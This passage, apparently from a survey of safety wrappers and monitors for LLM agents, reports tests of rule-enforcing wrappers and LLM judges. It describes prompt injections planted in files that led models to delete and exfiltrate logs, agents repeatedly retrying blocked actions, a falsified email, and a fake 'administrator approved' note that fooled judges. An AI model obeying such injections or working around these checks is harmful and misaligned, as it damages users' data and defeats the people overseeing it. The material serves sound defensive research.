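where *R* is the number of state-action pairs with uncertain results and δ is the accepted probability that the logs are misleading. The calculation may shift up to β/2 of the probability to the worst result. Suppose *n* = 4,000, *m* = 2, *R* = 100 and δ = 0.05. Then β ≈ 0.064, so even if an action was harmless all 4,000 times, the calculation allows for a 3.2% chance of harm. If the logs contain too few uses of an action, the calculation assumes its worst possible result. The wrapper can therefore block dangers that never appear in the logs, but only if engineers have listed them as possible.

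An algorithm begins by permitting everything and forbids one action in one state at a time until the risk is within the chosen budget.

#### One wrapper, several language models

In the file-system test, the agent had to make an authorised change in the protected directory. It could cause harm by gaining write access there without confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending data out. The risk budget was 5% over ten executed calls. The logs contained 4,000 runs by a scripted agent that never performed either harmful sequence.

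The resulting wrapper forbade about 4 of 96 state-action pairs. A simpler wrapper that relied directly on the observed frequencies forbade none and certified zero risk, yet an adversarial controller caused harm every time.

Baheri and Wei then put small language models from the Qwen2.5 family behind the unchanged first wrapper. In 39 of each model's 150 runs, the first file the model read contained a prompt injection, an instruction planted by an attacker, in this case to delete the production logs and send them out.

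| Controller | Harmful runs, no wrapper | Harmful runs, wrapper | Success, no wrapper | Success, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

Without the wrapper, the attack succeeded against the largest model in 31 of the 39 runs. The wrapper blocked the deletions and left the success rate unchanged. The 3-billion-parameter model usually tried to change permissions before getting confirmation. When the wrapper blocked the change, the model often got confirmation and then finished the task.

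No wrapped agent caused harm in 1,050 runs across seven controllers. The certified risk for this sandbox was 0.00, so this result mainly shows that the sandbox matched the model. A separate test on a grid with known probabilities is better evidence for the certificates. Baheri and Wei drew 100 sets of 12,000 logged runs and built a new wrapper from each set. The true worst-case risk never exceeded the certified risk, but the certificates were conservative, with the true risk averaging 0.8% compared with a certified 7.4%.

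The first assumption is the hardest to justify for an agent that works with text. If the omitted history can change the probabilities by up to η, summed over all results, the bound rises by up to *T*η/2, where *T* is the number of calls. With *T* = 10, an η of 0.01 adds up to 5 percentage points, as much as the whole risk budget. Baheri and Wei propose a statistical test for this dependence. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in 4 of 7 state-action pairs. But the test checks only the previous state, so it can miss an influence from earlier in the transcript.

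### Deadlock without an empty set

If *D*(*s*) were empty, the agent would have no permitted call, just as a deadlocked process has no next event. Baheri and Wei prevent this by permitting a halt in every state. But a wrapper that permits only halting also meets every risk budget, and it is as useless as the wrapper that accepts every request and sends nothing to the robot. The 1.5-billion-parameter model came close to this, because it always started with the forbidden permission change and ended by halting.

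A more useful requirement is that the agent can still reach its goal through permitted calls. Baheri and Wei's algorithm gives priority to prohibitions that leave such a route open, but it doesn't guarantee that one will remain.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn written policies into wrapper rules. The model turned an instruction to authenticate the user before doing anything else into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past this point. A deadlock check that counts refusals as events would miss this fault, because the agent can keep proposing calls and the wrapper can keep refusing them.

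Yu and colleagues repair such rules automatically by exempting the tools that can satisfy them. But they check each rule separately, and they acknowledge that two rules can pass this check and still block each other. Suppose one rule requires a lookup before any confirmation and another requires a confirmation before any lookup. Either rule would work alone, but together they block both actions, just as the wrapper and the ground pilot each waited for the other.

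### Ten calls are not ten seconds

Baheri and Wei's limit of ten calls counts only executed calls, not blocked proposals. The wrapper halts the agent at the fourth refusal in a row, so the agent could make three forbidden proposals before each permitted one, or 40 proposals in total. If the model took 5 seconds per proposal, it would need 200 seconds instead of 50, not counting the time the tools take. If repeated refusals didn't halt the agent, it could propose forbidden calls forever and never reach the limit.

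Agents sometimes retry blocked actions. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a wrapper whose decision procedure they had verified in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. An agent with a 2-billion-parameter model made 271 blocked attempts at 141 different actions. When the wrapper also reported which rule the model had broken, the figures fell to 144 attempts at 104 actions.

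PocketFlow's limit on steps doesn't guarantee a deadline, because Moon and Varshney's model has no clock. Proving a deadline would require a timed model, as it does for a robot. The language model's response time doesn't matter if the wrapper can act alone, for example by blocking all further calls after the user revokes access. Blocking further calls doesn't stop a tool that is already running, however.

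### Checking a language model's driving decisions

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) wraps a language model that chooses manoeuvres for a simulated car. The model receives a written description of the traffic and ranks three pairs of actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane". The actions have physical consequences, but there are at most 12 pairs to choose from, since there are four choices of speed and three of lane.

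The wrapper translates each pair into a formula in temporal logic. "Stop", for example, means that the car eventually comes to a standstill and stays there. Reachability analysis then computes the states the car could reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding other vehicles. If this set becomes empty within the planning period, the wrapper rejects the pair and tries the next one. If all three fail, or the model doesn't answer in time, the car follows a fallback trajectory.

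In one example, the user asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to drive faster as the car approached an intersection. The model first suggested accelerating into the right lane, then changing lane at the same speed. Both would have caused a collision with the predicted traffic. Its third suggestion, to slow down and stay in lane, passed, but it failed once the researchers added formal traffic rules. The car was already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, so the fallback brought it to a stop.

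At least one of the three suggestions passed the check in 99.8% of 800 recorded urban scenes. This figure uses the recorded movements of the other vehicles, which a car on the road can't know in advance. Lin and colleagues therefore also ran a highway simulation with two kinds of prediction, one for the most likely movements and one for all movements within set limits. They compared their system with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver with no formal check. The ranges cover three traffic settings, with 30 runs each.

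| System | Runs without a collision | Average distance | Steps using the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | 95–117 m | – |
| SanDRA, most likely movements | 73–83% | 94–114 m | 7% |
| SanDRA, all movements | 100% | 86–114 m | 4–8% |
| SanDRA, all movements and traffic rules | 100% | 70–86 m | 26–27% |

The check prevented every collision only when it covered all possible movements. Adding traffic rules made the car brake much more, partly because it started many runs too close to the vehicle ahead. Each run lasted only six seconds, so the 90 runs for each version total nine minutes of driving.

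Like other reachability methods, SanDRA slightly overestimates the set of states the car can reach. This is cautious if the aim is to show that no reachable state is dangerous. But SanDRA accepts a manoeuvre when at least one suitable state remains in the set, and the real car may be unable to reach that state. The long-term safety guarantee therefore depends on the fallback trajectory, which the system computes in parallel.

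GPT-4o was too slow for the simulated car. It took 5.56 seconds on average to answer, but the car needed a new decision every 0.2 seconds, so the simulation must have waited for the model. A real car would have spent most of that time on its fallback. A smaller model on a local computer answered in 0.67 seconds, which is still too slow. The check took 0.033 seconds, and checking all 12 pairs without a language model was faster than asking either model. The language model is therefore not needed here to find safe manoeuvres, but it is useful for choosing among them.

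### A deleted file and a misleading email

Suppose an agent must never delete anything in the folder */records*. The wrapper can resolve the path in each *delete* call and reject the call if the file is in that folder. Engineers can prove that it does this for every path. An attacker may still convince the model that the user wants the records deleted, but the wrapper will reject the calls, and the files will remain as long as the agent has no other way to delete them.

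Suppose the agent may send one email to Alice summarising an inspection report. According to the report, a valve failed its test, but the agent writes that it passed. The recipient, the tool and the number of emails are all permitted. If the wrapper's rules don't refer to the email's wording, the wrapper must either block both this false email and an accurate one, or allow both. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes the result of such a check as "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee".

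Tests show the same limit. Yu and colleagues' wrapper blocked every payment to an attacker's account in a simulated bank, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent the payment to someone the user had paid before, which the policy permits. Sankar and colleagues' wrapper reduced the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%. For attacks whose harm lies in the agent's written reply, it reduced the success rate only from 41.0% to 30.2% in customer-service and travel runs. The agents' success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the test setup gave them no permission to change anything.

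Designers can narrow the gap by controlling where a text comes from. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent that may email the public part of a report to Alice once. The wrapper checks that a trusted program produced the email's text and that the address came from the official directory. The first policy still allowed an attacker's text if the agent ran it through the trusted program, so the paper adds a rule that the program's input must be the report. This works because the agent no longer writes the email, so it doesn't help if the agent's job is to write the summary.

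The wrapper could instead use a second language model to judge each call. In Ray's tests, a judge with 3 billion parameters reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of runs, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. Attackers can also target the judge. In a separate test, when Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Engineers can prove that the wrapper enforces the judge's verdict, but they have no comparable proof that the verdict is right.
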